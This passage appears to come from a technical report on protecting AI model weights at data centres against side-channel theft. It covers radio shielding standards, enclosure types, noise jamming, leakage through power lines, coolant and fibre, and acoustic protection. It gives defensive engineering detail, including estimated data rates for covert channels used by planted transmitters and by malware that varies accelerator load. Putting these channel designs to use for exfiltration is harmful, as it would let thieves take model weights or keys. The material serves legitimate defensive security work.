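| Plane wave | 100 MHz, 400 MHz, 1 GHz, 10 GHz | Transmitter at least 6 m from the wall where practical, receiver at least 5 cm from it |

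A chart gives the required attenuation for each field, and the text does not repeat the numbers. *In Compliance Magazine* gives the requirement at 10 GHz as 100 dB. The only attenuation figure in the text is for the power filters, which must also reach 100 dB, from 1 kHz upwards. A contract should reproduce the chart field by field, because a builder given only the figure of 100 dB would not know whether it applies to low-frequency magnetic fields, where it would be extremely hard to achieve.

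The specification's test frequencies don't match the signals that matter most for AI hardware. Researchers have picked up a GPU's memory clock at about 1.7 GHz and its core clock at 2.565 GHz, but the specification has no test point between 1 and 10 GHz. NSA reserves the right to demand tests at other frequencies. A company should reserve the same right and list the clock frequencies of its own accelerators.

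For bolted rooms, NAVFAC suggests a less demanding standard of at least 60 dB against electric fields and plane waves from 1 kHz to 18 GHz. For magnetic fields it suggests 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 50 dB at 10 MHz. The same guide also describes these rooms as suitable for 50 dB of protection, so the designer has to choose a figure before inviting bids. Krieger Specialty Products' *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015), a door maker's guide, also lists NSA 73-2A, an older specification for foil enclosures.

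### Welded steel, bolted panels and foil

USACE recommends welded steel where a facility needs 100 dB of shielding for many years. The sheets are usually about 1.9 millimetres thick, and continuous welds join them into a single box that includes the floor. The floor is the hardest part to maintain. Builders often cover it with a concrete slab, but the US Air Force opposes this because it makes the steel underneath hard to test or repair.

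Bolted rooms are made of plywood or hardboard panels with thin steel on both faces. Steel strips clamp the edges together, with a screw every 75 to 100 millimetres. Workers can take the room apart and move it, which would suit a company that leases its data centre. USACE associates this method with 50 dB of shielding and a service life of ten years or less, and warns that it needs more maintenance and access to the panels.

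In Compliance Magazine, by contrast, reports that modular rooms can provide 100 dB up to 10 GHz. Both may be right, because USACE describes the protection a room maintains over time, while the magazine describes what a good room can achieve. Shielding weakens as screws loosen, floors settle and heavy equipment shifts the joints. NSA requires the full attenuation to last at least five years without anyone retightening the bolts, whereas NAVFAC requires only a one-year warranty on the whole enclosure. An owner with bolted panels should expect to keep checking them.

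According to WBDG, an online library of building guidance, two new specifications replaced USACE's guide in May 2026. One covers radio shielding, and the other covers protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The physical difference between welded and clamped joints has not changed, but a new contract should use the current documents.

Foil is the usual choice when a government reviewer orders shielding for a SCIF. The maker of a widely used foil reports more than 100 dB of attenuation between 100 MHz and about 1.5 GHz, and less above that. Those figures come from a small sample under ideal conditions. In a real wall, every screw that holds the next layer of plasterboard goes through the foil. The standard design also covers only the walls, with a strip 15 to 20 centimetres wide folded over at the floor and ceiling, so signals can leave through the floor and ceiling.

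An article in In Compliance Magazine compared measurements from a room built to NSA 94-106 with those from a foil-walled SCIF that had shielded doors, filters and treated vents. The foil-walled SCIF provided at least 55 dB less attenuation on average, and up to 80 dB less at worst. If the first room provided 100 dB, the SCIF provided about 45 dB on average and 20 dB at its weakest point. Windows made the SCIF's shielding worse than it needed to be, but the builders had not yet put up the last layer of plasterboard with its extra screws. The project required only 10 to 30 dB, so the result was not necessarily a failure.

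Ceilings in a data hall are hard to shield, whatever the material, because they carry pipes, cables and ducts. According to the magazine, the threaded rods that support these may pierce the shield hundreds or thousands of times, and plumbers and electricians seldom know how to seal the holes. A steel frame standing on the floor inside the shield would avoid most of the holes. Pipes that serve other parts of the building should go around the shielded area.

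| | Welded steel | Bolted panels | Foil in a plasterboard wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical attenuation | 100 dB | 50 dB maintained; up to 100 dB when new | Tens of decibels |
| Main weakness | Hard to alter; floor hard to inspect | Joints loosen | Screws, and often no floor or ceiling shield |
| Best use | A permanent hall | A leased site or a small room | An office where distance does most of the work |

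### How much attenuation is enough?

In the far field, every 20 dB of shielding cuts a receiver's range to a tenth, so 60 dB cuts it to a thousandth. Xiao and colleagues' dish antenna recovered model architectures from just over 10 metres away. With a 60 dB shield around the GPU, the antenna would have to be about a centimetre from the GPU to receive the same signal strength, which would put it inside the shield. The malicious software in Zhan and colleagues' experiment had a range of about 3 metres when the computer had a metal case, and the same shielding would reduce that to 3 millimetres. A shield that actually provides 60 dB at the relevant frequencies would therefore stop every radio attack on AI hardware demonstrated so far, with a large margin for better receivers.

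A planted transmitter is much harder to contain. If someone hides a 1-watt transmitter, about as strong as a mobile phone, inside a 100 dB shield, one ten-billionth of a watt gets out. With a simple antenna 10 metres away and a near-perfect receiver, the theoretical capacity at 1 GHz is about 200 kbit/s, enough to send a trillion-parameter model in about 15 months. A directional antenna could cut the time to weeks.

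This is a best case for the thief, since real receivers do worse and a transmitter that runs for months would be easy to detect from inside the enclosure. But it means that a site would still need to search for planted hardware after raising its shielding from 60 to 100 dB. Once a shield reliably gives 60 dB, spending on inspections and radio sensors would probably improve security more than adding another 40 dB of shielding.

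### Building, room, group or single rack

A shield protects only against receivers on the other side of it. A steel shell around the whole building blocks signals from reaching an antenna in the street but not a device that a technician leaves in the hall. Moving the shield closer to the accelerators protects against more people but increases the number of cables and pipes that have to cross it.

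| Shield around | Stops receivers | Upkeep | Fit with liquid-cooled AI racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Outside the building | Kilometres of seam, and a floor that is hard to test | Racks need no changes; every utility crosses the shield |
| Room | In other rooms and outside | Busy doors and ceiling fixings | Racks need no changes; power and water cross at a few large entries |
| Group of racks | Elsewhere in the hall | Panels and doors that staff open for repairs | Fibres within the group stay inside |
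| Single rack | Anywhere outside the rack, including the next one | Contacts on every rack, resealed after each repair | Every fibre, pipe and power cable needs its own treated entry |

A large building is hard to shield as a whole. A hall 100 metres square and 8 metres high needs about 23,000 square metres of shielding, including its floor. Sheets measuring 1.2 by 2.4 metres would have about 29 kilometres of seams between them, and a single bad joint could spoil the shielding. USACE advises placing the shield of a large facility at least 1 metre inside the outer walls so that people can reach both sides. If the floor lies directly on the ground, nobody can put an antenna beneath it to run the standard attenuation test.

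A shielded rack is more practical with liquid cooling than with air alone. If a rack draws 120 kW and air carries away all the heat, warming by 15 °C, the rack needs about 6.6 cubic metres of air a second. NAVFAC limits the pressure lost in a honeycomb vent at an air speed of 3 metres a second. At that speed, the incoming air would need 2.2 square metres of vent, but the whole front of a rack is only about 1.3 square metres. If liquid removes 85 per cent of the heat, a third of a square metre of vent is enough.

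One reason to shield several racks together is that fewer fibres have to cross a shield than if each rack had its own. The fibres between the racks stay inside, and only those to the rest of the data centre cross. MIRI estimates that a group of eight racks used for training large models would need hundreds of optical transceivers for those outside links. A group that only runs finished models could work with a few.

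Shielding each rack separately lets staff switch a rack off before opening it, so it radiates nothing while the shield is open. They can't switch off a whole room each time a technician comes in.

Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around each Red Zone. They also require shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106 for machines that process protected models in a Weight Enclave, but their draft leaves open whether the racks need the full specification or a reduced version. NSA wrote the specification for enclosures that people walk into, and some of its tests do not suit a cabinet. The magnetic and electric tests put each antenna about 30 centimetres from the wall, which in a normal rack is the middle of the server space. A tester could therefore check only an empty rack, before the pipes and fibres most likely to leak radio signals were connected.

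The racks could reasonably have a lower attenuation requirement if the room is also shielded. The attenuation of two separate shields roughly adds up, so a 50 dB rack in a 50 dB room would weaken signals by about 100 dB outside the room without needing a 100 dB cabinet door. For a receiver hidden in the room, the attenuation would be only 50 dB. The two figures add up only if the openings in each shield are treated separately, because one unfiltered cable running through both shields would defeat them.

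### Adding noise and sensors to a simple enclosure

MIRI proposes a cheaper design that relies less on the quality of the metal. A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds eight racks on at least five sides, with metal plates under the racks if there is no full floor. More sheet metal separates the racks from one another. Air, water and cables pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and honeycomb covers the vents.

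The bends work well against sound and light, but alone they would do little against radio, because a metal duct wider than its cutoff size will guide a radio wave around a corner. The honeycomb provides most of the radio protection, and any wide duct without it would leave a large gap in the shield.

Directional antennas inside the enclosure fill the air around the racks with random radio noise that is far stronger than the machines' emissions but too weak to harm the machines. A receiver behind each noise source checks for signals that should not be there. It can subtract the noise or listen during brief, unpredictable pauses that end before a hidden transmitter can react. An inspector can also test the enclosure simply by measuring from outside how much of the noise escapes.

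The survey's formula for the signal-to-noise ratio combines the effects of the wall and the noise. It applies to a receiver surrounded by noise, such as one hidden in the next rack. For an antenna outside the enclosure, the wall weakens the noise as much as the signal, so better shielding does not lower the ratio until the escaping noise falls below the natural background.

The noise can still be very effective by itself. A 1-watt source spread evenly over 1 GHz would limit a 1-microwatt transmitter in the same band to about 1.4 kbit/s, however thin the wall is. A 1-watt transmitter could in theory send 1 Gbit/s through the same noise, but the sensors should detect it easily. They would probably have the most trouble detecting malicious software that varies a memory clock's ordinary emissions, because its signal resembles normal work. Against such software, the defender has to rely on the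 noise and the shield.

MIRI estimates the parts for eight racks at $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price at $4 million each. The 68 square metres of sheet steel would cost only $310 to $445 before cutting and assembly. Power filters are probably the largest item, followed by the noise and sensing equipment. The range is wide because the estimate assumes mass production for data centres around the world, whereas manufacturers now make most such filters by hand to order. A company fitting out one hall would therefore probably pay more.

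The parts estimate also excludes labor. The design needs guards and unannounced inspections, since anyone who can reach the enclosure can cut a hole in it or disable a sensor. MIRI estimates that searching ten racks for planted devices would dismantle or destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars, hundreds of times the cost of the enclosure. A company that owns the racks can inspect them more gently, for example when they arrive or during repairs. No one has built the design yet, so its attenuation and the sensitivity of its sensors will be unknown until someone measures a prototype with the racks running.

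The noise source may be illegal for a private company to use. MIRI suggests that the enclosure might help by keeping the noise inside, but its study does not cover the law. In the United States, the Communications Act forbids wilful interference with licensed or government radio, and the Federal Communications Commission treats private use of a jammer as unlawful even on the user's own premises. The Commission also prohibits selling or importing jammers for such use. A company should get the regulator's written agreement before buying the equipment, even though it could argue that noise trapped inside a metal box interferes with nobody. The enclosure and the listening sensors do not depend on that permission, so a site can install them first. If the site later adds noise, a switch on each door should turn the source off when the door opens. The racks inside should therefore stop handling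 protected models before anyone opens the door.

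## Power lines, cooling pipes and data cables

A shielded hall still needs power lines, cooling pipes and data cables, and each can conduct a signal through the wall. Distance weakens these signals much less than it weakens radio. In the far field, a radio signal loses 40 dB between 10 metres and a kilometre from its source. *PowerHammer* cites a loss of only about 10 dB per kilometre for low-frequency signals on building wiring. Noise from other equipment on the line usually limits an eavesdropper more than distance does.

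### What the power supply reveals about the work

During training, thousands of accelerators calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. They draw less power during the exchange, so the site's load rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether inspectors could use this rhythm to find undeclared training. A spy with access to the site's power meter could use the same method.

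The rhythm drifts as machines slow down or warm up. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 per cent of those whose rhythm drifted by about 0.1 Hz. Kimpson's team therefore divided each five-minute recording into short overlapping frames and followed the strongest frequency from one frame to the next. This method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of recordings that contained no training run. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

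The recordings were simulated, so the method still needs testing at a real site. It also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it. An experiment closer to the chip gives stronger evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp, cited by Kimpson and colleagues, clamped a fast current probe around a GPU's supply cables and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy.

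Some changes in power draw are large enough to see without analysis. According to the 2026 review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a facility's power can fall from nearly full load to 20–25 per cent within seconds when many accelerators go idle. At a 100 MW site, that is a drop of about 75 MW. A billing meter that averages over several minutes would miss the one-second rhythm, but would still show when a long run started and stopped.

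The length of the training cycle depends on the model's size, the batch size, the network and the hardware, so an observer can't work out any one of them from the cycle length alone. None of this research recovers weights from a site's power supply. The owner should assume that the electricity company can tell roughly when a large training run is under way, and decide whether that matters.

### What malicious software can send

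*PowerHammer* describes how software can leak data from a computer through its power cable. The software, running with ordinary user privileges, switched processor cores rapidly between full load and idle, which changed the current the computer drew. A current sensor clipped around a power cable picked up these changes, and a laptop recorded them through its audio socket at frequencies up to 24 kHz. The data rate fell from 1 kbit/s on a desktop's own cable to 10 bit/s at the main electrical panel, where about 4 per cent of bits were wrong.

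The researchers also suggest that a more elaborate signal could reach 4 kbit/s, but their formulas give 3 kbit/s and a bandwidth of 35 kHz, which is more than their equipment could record. A designer should treat the measured rates as evidence of what software has done, and the theoretical capacity of the line as the limit.

Other work on the computer interfered with the signal. Playing a video weakened it by at least a quarter, and heavy calculation caused many more errors. AI servers run heavy calculations most of the time, which should make this attack harder. But software that controlled the accelerators could vary a far larger load than that of a desktop processor.

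Wolf and colleagues at Southern Methodist University plugged a sensor into a nearby outlet on the same circuit breaker as a rack of several servers, without touching the rack's cable. Software in a virtual machine on one server alternated between idle and full load every second. A peak at 30 to 35 kHz in the sensor's signal disappeared whenever the load rose, clearly enough to see on a screen. The researchers suspect that the peak came from the fans in the power supplies, but have not confirmed this.

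Sending a 256-bit key at the demonstrated rate of 1 bit/s would take a little over four minutes. The team calculated a limit of 7.63 bit/s for their most noise-resistant settings, but never switched the load more than once a second. They estimated that they could read over 95 per cent of the bits correctly with noise 8 dB stronger than the signal. That noise was also simulated, and they call their test conditions "somewhat ideal". A rack of busy servers would be a much better test.

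### Why a filter always leaves a gap

A power filter uses coils and capacitors to block fast signals while letting mains power through. The coils sit in the path of the current and resist rapid changes in it, and the capacitors divert fast signals to ground. Blocking starts at the cutoff frequency, and the range below it is called the passband.

The cutoff can't be too close to the mains frequency. Suppose a simple filter has one coil, which opposes current as strongly as the load does at the cutoff. A coil's opposition is proportional to frequency, so on a 60 Hz supply

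coil's opposition ÷ load's opposition = 60 / (cutoff in Hz)

This is 0.6 per cent for a 10 kHz cutoff, 6 per cent for 1 kHz and 60 per cent for 100 Hz. With a 100 Hz cutoff, the coil would seriously disturb the supply, so MIRI expects the passband to extend to at least ten times the mains frequency.

Above a filter's cutoff frequency, each coil or capacitor adds about 20 dB of attenuation for every tenfold rise in frequency. A filter with five of these parts and a 1 kHz cutoff would give about 100 dB at 10 kHz. To give 100 dB at 1 kHz, as NSA 94-106 requires, a five-part filter would need a cutoff of 100 Hz. A practical filter needs more parts instead, which makes it bigger and more expensive.

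Buyers also can't rely on a computer's built-in filter. *PowerHammer* notes that US limits on interference conducted along power lines start at 150 or 450 kHz, far above the frequencies its attack uses. A separate filter with a 10 kHz cutoff would weaken the signal that Wolf and colleagues found, but would let through the lower part of *PowerHammer*'s range.

A 10 kHz passband has a capacity of 10,000 × log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. The table takes MIRI's figures for one cable and for the 64 power cables of an eight-rack group and extends them to weaker signals.

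| Signal relative to noise | One cable | 64 cables | Time to send a 256-bit key on one cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB above | 67 kbit/s | 4.3 Mbit/s | 0.004 seconds |
| Equal | 10 kbit/s | 640 kbit/s | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 dB below | 144 bit/s | 9.2 kbit/s | 1.8 seconds |
| 27 dB below | 29 bit/s | 1.8 kbit/s | 9 seconds |

To use all 64 cables, an eavesdropper would have to reach each one separately, which means getting into the building. Outside, the cables have merged into a few large feeders. A three-phase feeder has three live conductors, so it offers roughly three channels, or about 200 kbit/s in the table's best case. Noise from other equipment on the feeder would lower this rate.

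MIRI proposes preventing most leakage through cables by fitting each one with a device that adds random noise, subtracts it again and checks for any remaining signal. It expects this to limit leaks to tens of bits per second per cable. That would protect the weights of a large model, but a cryptographic key could still leak in seconds.

### The size and cost of filters for AI racks

A power-line filter with a low cutoff frequency and a high current rating is large and heavy. A rack that draws 120 kW from a 415-volt three-phase supply takes about 167 amps through each live conductor, and eight such racks take more than 1,300. The energy stored in a filter's coil grows with the square of the current, and a coil that stores more energy generally needs a larger core. Lowering the cutoff from 10 kHz to 1 kHz also requires about ten times the inductance and capacitance.

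A filter that wasted only 0.5 per cent of a 120 kW rack's power would also add 600 watts of heat for the cooling system to remove.

NSA's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (TEMPEST/2-95, 1995) recommends filtering each piece of equipment rather than the whole building. Filters for a whole building are expensive and generally less effective, partly because a large current can saturate their coils. The coils' cores then can't magnetise any further, and the filters stop working properly. The filter's maker needs to know the electrical properties of the supply and load, since a filter can perform much worse on a real rack than on a test bench. NSA doesn't consider even a good filter a sure way to suppress leaks.

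MIRI's parts estimate for eight racks would allow only about $550 to $2,300 for each of the 64 cables, even if all of it went to filters. A company ordering filters for one hall should expect to pay more. It should specify attenuation at full load in the contract and ask bidders to state weight, voltage drop and heat.

Poor installation can cancel the filter's benefit. The filter has to be mounted on the shield, with the unfiltered cable entirely on the protected side, because signals can pass between parallel filtered and unfiltered wires. The filter's capacitors also send a steady current to ground. At 60 Hz, a 10-microfarad capacitor on a 240-volt conductor carries about 0.9 amps, so the filter's metal case needs a permanent ground connection before anyone switches it on.

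### When a large load is not a mask

According to the NSA, a site needs no power filtering if its transformer is inside the inspectable space and supplies an average of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes, which is roughly 100 kW for computers. The rule presumably works because the signals from many different machines mask one another. In 1995, a load that size would have meant a large computer room.

A single AI rack can now exceed that threshold. During training, thousands of accelerators change their load in step, so a larger site produces larger regular swings in power draw. The exemption is therefore a poor guide for an AI hall. A large mixed load may still hide the activity of software that controls only one machine, since a 1 kW accelerator accounts for a hundred-thousandth of a 100 MW load.

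### Transformers, converters and batteries

Filters can't remove the regular variation in power draw that training causes. A variation that repeats every second in a 60 Hz current appears at 59 and 61 Hz, so any filter that passes mains power also passes the variation.

An isolation transformer transfers power between two coils through a magnetic field, with no direct electrical connection. It reduces noise that travels through shared ground wiring, and the NSA considers a type with three internal shields very effective against conducted leaks. The transformer should be close to the racks, preferably in the same room. Some designs connect the ground and neutral wires on both sides, which weakens the isolation. Like a filter, a transformer lets slow changes in load through.

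An uninterruptible power supply can convert the mains to direct current and then make new alternating current for the racks. This blocks many fast signals, but the supply still draws more power from the mains when the racks use more, unless stored energy covers the difference.

Smoothing the rhythm in a site's power draw takes little energy. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, a training run's load falls by about 30 per cent during each exchange. At a 100 MW site, a 30 MW dip lasting a third of a second amounts to 10 megajoules, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours. But the storage has to absorb and release tens of megawatts about 86,000 times a day, which would wear out many batteries. Capacitors or flywheels may work better. The site would need 75 megawatt-hours of storage to hide an hour-long pause in which the load fell by 75 MW.

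Smoothing the power draw also keeps the load on the grid steady, so a site may install storage anyway. If an international agreement required inspectors to watch for training, they would need to place their meter between the storage and the racks.

Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power conditioning for each Red Zone to prevent analysis of its power lines, but they don't specify which frequencies the conditioning must block or by how much. They also don't specify how to isolate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share. NSA recommends a separate feeder for red equipment, with lights, ventilation and black equipment on another feeder. A designer could adopt that rule and add a filter specification and a limit on visible load changes.

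### Pipes and coolant

A metal pipe can pick up a signal inside the hall and carry it out. If the hall has a radio shield, the builder should bond the pipe to the shield all the way round where it passes through the wall, so that the signal flows into the shield. If there is no shield, NSA's usual remedy is a non-conducting section of pipe at the edge of the inspectable space. Safety rules may forbid such a section in sprinkler pipes or require a pipe to be bonded to the building.

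A plastic section of pipe stops current from flowing through the metal but not through the coolant. In MIRI's example, a column of treated water 2 metres long with a cross-section of 1 square centimetre has a resistance of about 20 million ohms, which is high, but a sensitive receiver can still detect a voltage through it. For a 10-millivolt signal, MIRI calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 dB over a bandwidth of 100 kHz, and a capacity of 1.5 Mbit/s. That ratio and bandwidth give a capacity of about 1.1 Mbit/s, but MIRI's more cautious figure of hundreds of kilobits per second still holds.

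A longer column would carry much less data, because resistance and stray capacitance both grow with length. A column ten times as long would have about a hundredth of the bandwidth and, by the same method, a capacity of around 15 kbit/s. No experiment has tested either figure, and the estimate assumes a planted transmitter in contact with the coolant. Water also carries signals less well in a grounded metal pipe than in a plastic hose, because the signal can escape into the metal.

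A sensible order is therefore to ground the coolant through a metal section first and put any plastic section after it. The plastic section shouldn't pass through the shield, because it could leave an opening for radio signals.

MIRI also suggests an air break, in which the water falls through open air into a tank inside the enclosure. If the tank is transparent, inspectors can check that nobody has hidden a cable in the pipe. The break also interrupts sound travelling through the water. A continuous stream still conducts electricity, so the water in the tank needs grounding too.

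An air break using an open tank would complicate a sealed cooling system, because the tank lets in air and dirt and requires another pump. A metal heat exchanger bonded to the shield would be easier to maintain. It keeps the rack's coolant separate from the building's water and grounds both, although sound can still cross it. Grounding is probably enough if the main concern is malicious software, but an air break makes more sense if the designer expects planted hardware.

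### Fibre and copper

Optical fibre is the best choice for data leaving the secure area because it doesn't pick up signals from nearby wires. The electronics at each end still radiate, so they belong inside the shield. The NSA treats a fibre cable with a metal strengthening wire like a copper cable.

Fibre can also carry hidden signals as light of another colour or as tiny changes in timing. MIRI proposes converting the light to an electrical signal at the boundary and retransmitting it from equipment the defender controls. This removes extra colours, but masking the timing changes also requires the equipment to send data on a fixed schedule. The converters cost hundreds of dollars each.

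Some copper lines will remain, such as those for alarms and building controls. NSA prefers optical isolators to filters on signal lines because a filter always conducts at the frequencies it is designed to pass. An isolator converts the signal to light, sends it across a gap and converts it back to an electrical signal. Good ones provide more than 120 dB of isolation at frequencies up to 10 GHz, but analog isolators, which carry continuously varying signals such as sound, can't block a leak that resembles the permitted signal.

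### Separating red and black wiring

Distance keeps the signal on a red cable, which carries readable protected data, from appearing on a black cable that leaves the site. NSA's 1995 guidance gives these minimum distances for sites with less than 20 metres of inspectable space around them:

| Red item | Black item | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | Black equipment, black power lines, and any wires or pipes leaving the site | 1 m |
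| Computer that meets the strictest emission limits | The same | 50 cm |
| Cable | Black power line, or black cable leaving the site | 5 cm |
| Cable running in parallel for more than 30 m | The same | 15 cm |
| Ordinary computer | Radio transmitter | 3 m |

The rules are looser where the owner controls more than 100 metres. There, the distances apply mainly to wires that leave the site or connect to a radio transmitter.

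The Department of Defense now refers builders to TEMPEST/1-13, which appears to have replaced this guidance and may specify different distances. A private builder should therefore treat the 1995 figures as a starting point and check them by measurement.

These distances are easier to keep in a dedicated AI hall than in an office because nearly all the hall's equipment is red. The designer can list the few black lines, such as those for alarms, lighting and telephones, and route them separately. The greatest risk comes later, when a contractor adds a sensor and runs its wire through the nearest cable tray.

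### Grounding

Every rack needs a ground wire for safety, and that wire is another conductor leading out of the rack. MIRI says leaks through rack frames are trivial to prevent by breaking the electrical contact between the racks and the enclosure. But an installation can't remove the safety ground, so the designer has to control where it goes.

A ground wire works well only if it is short compared with the signal's wavelength, because a longer one can act as an antenna. The NSA limits ground wires to one-twentieth of the wavelength at the highest frequency of interest. That limit is 1.5 metres at 10 MHz but only about 9 millimetres at 1.7 GHz, the frequency of one GPU memory clock. Wide metal straps or a bonded metal grid under the racks work better than long wires.

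The metal shield on a copper data cable should make contact all the way round at both ends, but this can create a loop through which unwanted current flows. Replacing the cable with metal-free optical fibre removes both the shield and the loop.

### Should encrypted traffic have a protected route?

A protected distribution system makes it hard for anyone to reach a cable unnoticed, usually with a hardened conduit, alarms or both. US government sites use one where unencrypted classified data passes through a less secure area. Ordinary SCIF rules don't require one if the data is encrypted.

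Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires a protected distribution system, built to the US standard CNSSI 7003, for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic between buildings. Traffic between sites must also pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

Protecting the cable route is useful even when the data is encrypted, because encryption can fail through faulty equipment or stolen keys, and an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later. US agencies urge organisations to move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, partly because of the risk of such recording. A protected route makes traffic harder to record and helps keep an eavesdropper from reading hidden signals in the timing or colour of the light, which encrypting the data doesn't remove.

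However, two independent encryption devices already give strong protection, and money spent on the conduit can't be spent on securing the machines at each end, where the data is readable. The draft's cap on outbound data also limits the damage. If the cap is low enough that copying out a model would take ten years, an eavesdropper who recorded the link for a year and later broke the encryption would have data equal to at most a tenth of the model's size. Most of it would probably be ordinary outputs, though these can be valuable too.

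Distance is the biggest practical objection to protected routes. A company can bury an alarmed conduit between two buildings on its own campus, but not along hundreds of kilometres of public land. The draft's summary limits protected routes to "nearby connections", while its detailed rule covers all enclave traffic leaving the Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices.

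The requirement is reasonable within a campus, especially if the company is already digging a trench for the fibre. For longer links, the draft should say that it relies on encryption and the data cap, and reserve encrypted physical media for any data the company can't risk an eavesdropper recording.

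## Keeping speech and machine sound inside

Radio shields and power filters do little to block sound. The honeycomb that blocks radio in an air vent lets sound through, and a welded steel wall carries vibration very well.

A site has three separate acoustic problems, though builders usually treat "acoustic protection" as one task. People outside may overhear staff discussing their work, which is the main danger to research methods. Machines make faint noises that depend on what they are computing, and these noises have exposed encryption keys. Hidden devices can send data by ultrasound (sound too high for people to hear), which is the only acoustic route fast enough to get a large model's weights out. A wall designed to block speech may do little to stop machine noise or ultrasound.

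### How much speech a wall lets through

Sound Transmission Class (STC) is a single number for how well a wall, door or window blocks sound at roughly the frequencies of speech. It is close to the loss in decibels, so a wall rated STC 45 passes about one thirty-thousandth of the sound energy, and one rated STC 50 passes a hundred-thousandth. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets two grades for SCIFs:

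| Grade | Rating | What a listener outside hears | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Group 3 | STC 45 or better | Loud speech faintly, but not the words; normal speech is unintelligible | The perimeter of any SCIF |
| Sound Group 4 | STC 50 or better | Loud singing, brass music or a radio at full volume, faintly or not at all | Rooms with amplified speech, such as video conferences |

*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, 2025) reports that the US intelligence director's office updated ICD 705 in 2025, so a builder should check these figures against the current documents.

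Both grades are based on accidental overhearing with the unaided ear, and the specifications explicitly exclude deliberate interception. Someone who presses a microphone against the wall and cleans up the recording could hear more, so a company that shares a wall with strangers should treat Sound Group 3 as a minimum.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for Sound Group 3 or 4 around every Red Zone but don't specify when each applies. Under the government's rule, Group 4 is for amplified speech, so Group 3 would be enough for any Red Zone without it. The draft also lets the choice of ICD 705 rules depend on whether the owner wants to protect research secrets as well as weights and keys. An owner who bans sensitive talk in a machine hall could therefore omit the speech rating there. The Department of Defense already allows perimeter doors without a sound rating where nobody holds sensitive discussions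 and an alarm system covers the area.

### A weak door in a good wall

Sound takes every available path, so the weakest part of a wall can cancel the benefit of the rest. To estimate the combined rating, add up the energy that each part lets through, in proportion to its area:

average fraction passed = (S₁ × 10^(−R₁/10) + S₂ × 10^(−R₂/10)) / (S₁ + S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the areas of the wall and the door, and R₁ and R₂ are their ratings. Engineers do this calculation separately at each frequency, but using the STC figures gives a fair estimate.

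A room has 18 square metres of wall rated STC 50 and a 2 square metre door rated STC 30. Multiplying each area by the fraction of sound it transmits gives 18 × 0.00001 = 0.00018 for the wall and 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 for the door. Dividing the total by 20 square metres gives 0.00011, which corresponds to a rating of about 40, so the room fails Sound Group 3. The door is a tenth of the area but accounts for 92 per cent of the sound that gets through.

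| Wall | Door | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| STC 50 | STC 30 | 40 |
| STC 60 | STC 30 | 40 |
| STC 50 | STC 45 | 49 |
| STC 50 | STC 45, with an open 5 mm gap under it | 36 |

A better door gains 9 points here, while even a much better wall gains almost nothing. The last row assumes a 1-metre-wide door and a gap that passes all the sound that reaches it. A worn threshold seal can therefore weaken the soundproofing more than a cheap door does.

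Doors and walls also block less sound in a building than in a laboratory. The Department of Defense tells designers to buy doors and walls with a factory rating of STC 50 where the finished perimeter needs STC 45, and STC 55 where it needs STC 50. Sound-rated doors are heavy, so their frames need structural support. Their hinges should lift the door as it opens and lower it onto its seal as it closes.

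Workers usually raise plasterboard on a spacer when fitting it, which leaves a gap of 3 to 6 millimetres at the bottom. They have to fill this gap on both sides of the wall with a sealant that stays soft. Packing too much insulation into the wall, or using foam that hardens, can make the wall block less sound. Air ducts need baffles or bends, which restrict airflow, so the ventilation designer has to allow for them early.

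### Masking what still gets through

Where construction doesn't block enough sound, a site can add noise to the paths that leak. Loudspeakers go close to doors and windows and face away from the conversation. Transducers, which make a surface vibrate, go on shared walls, window panes and ducts. The noise should come from the same surface as the leaking speech, because an eavesdropper with several microphones can partly separate sounds that come from different places.

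The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the masking sound to be louder than the conversation. This is easier to achieve with a transducer on a duct than with a loudspeaker in the room, because people raise their voices to talk over noise.

The noise generator belongs inside the secure area, where an outsider can't turn it down. A loudspeaker can also work as a microphone, so a wire from it to a generator outside could carry speech out of the room. The specifications require a permanently installed generator with no radio receiver, and staff must disable any function that records sound. If the accrediting official considers the risk low, a loudspeaker may go outside the door, with its cable in rigid conduit.

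The specifications allow recorded noise from a disc or digital player, which is good enough against a passerby. But a deliberate eavesdropper who has the same recording can subtract it. Even without a copy, they could reconstruct a looped track by averaging many repeats, since the noise stays the same while the speech changes. The noise therefore has to be unpredictable, as with the radio jamming that MIRI proposes. A generator that produces fresh random noise meets this requirement.

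To set the volume, staff raise each loudspeaker's level until a person listening outside can't understand what people inside are saying, then fix it there. Other noise in the building can also hide speech, so the test should take place when the ventilation is at its quietest. A harder version uses a list of unrelated words that the listener hasn't seen, because people can guess missing words in an ordinary sentence.

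Soundproofing doesn't help if there is a microphone in the room. According to *Side Channels*, Russian spies reportedly picked up conversations in unshielded SCIFs by hacking officials' phones. Microphones also pick up typing. In 2005, researchers decoded text from about ten minutes of recorded typing on a keyboard they had never touched, and by 2016 others could reconstruct much of what someone typed during a Skype call. Phone lockers outside the door may therefore protect a research office better than another layer of plasterboard. Public-address loudspeakers required by fire rules can stay, but the specifications call for an amplifier on the incoming line, presumably because it passes signals into the room but not out.

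### Encryption keys from the sound of a laptop

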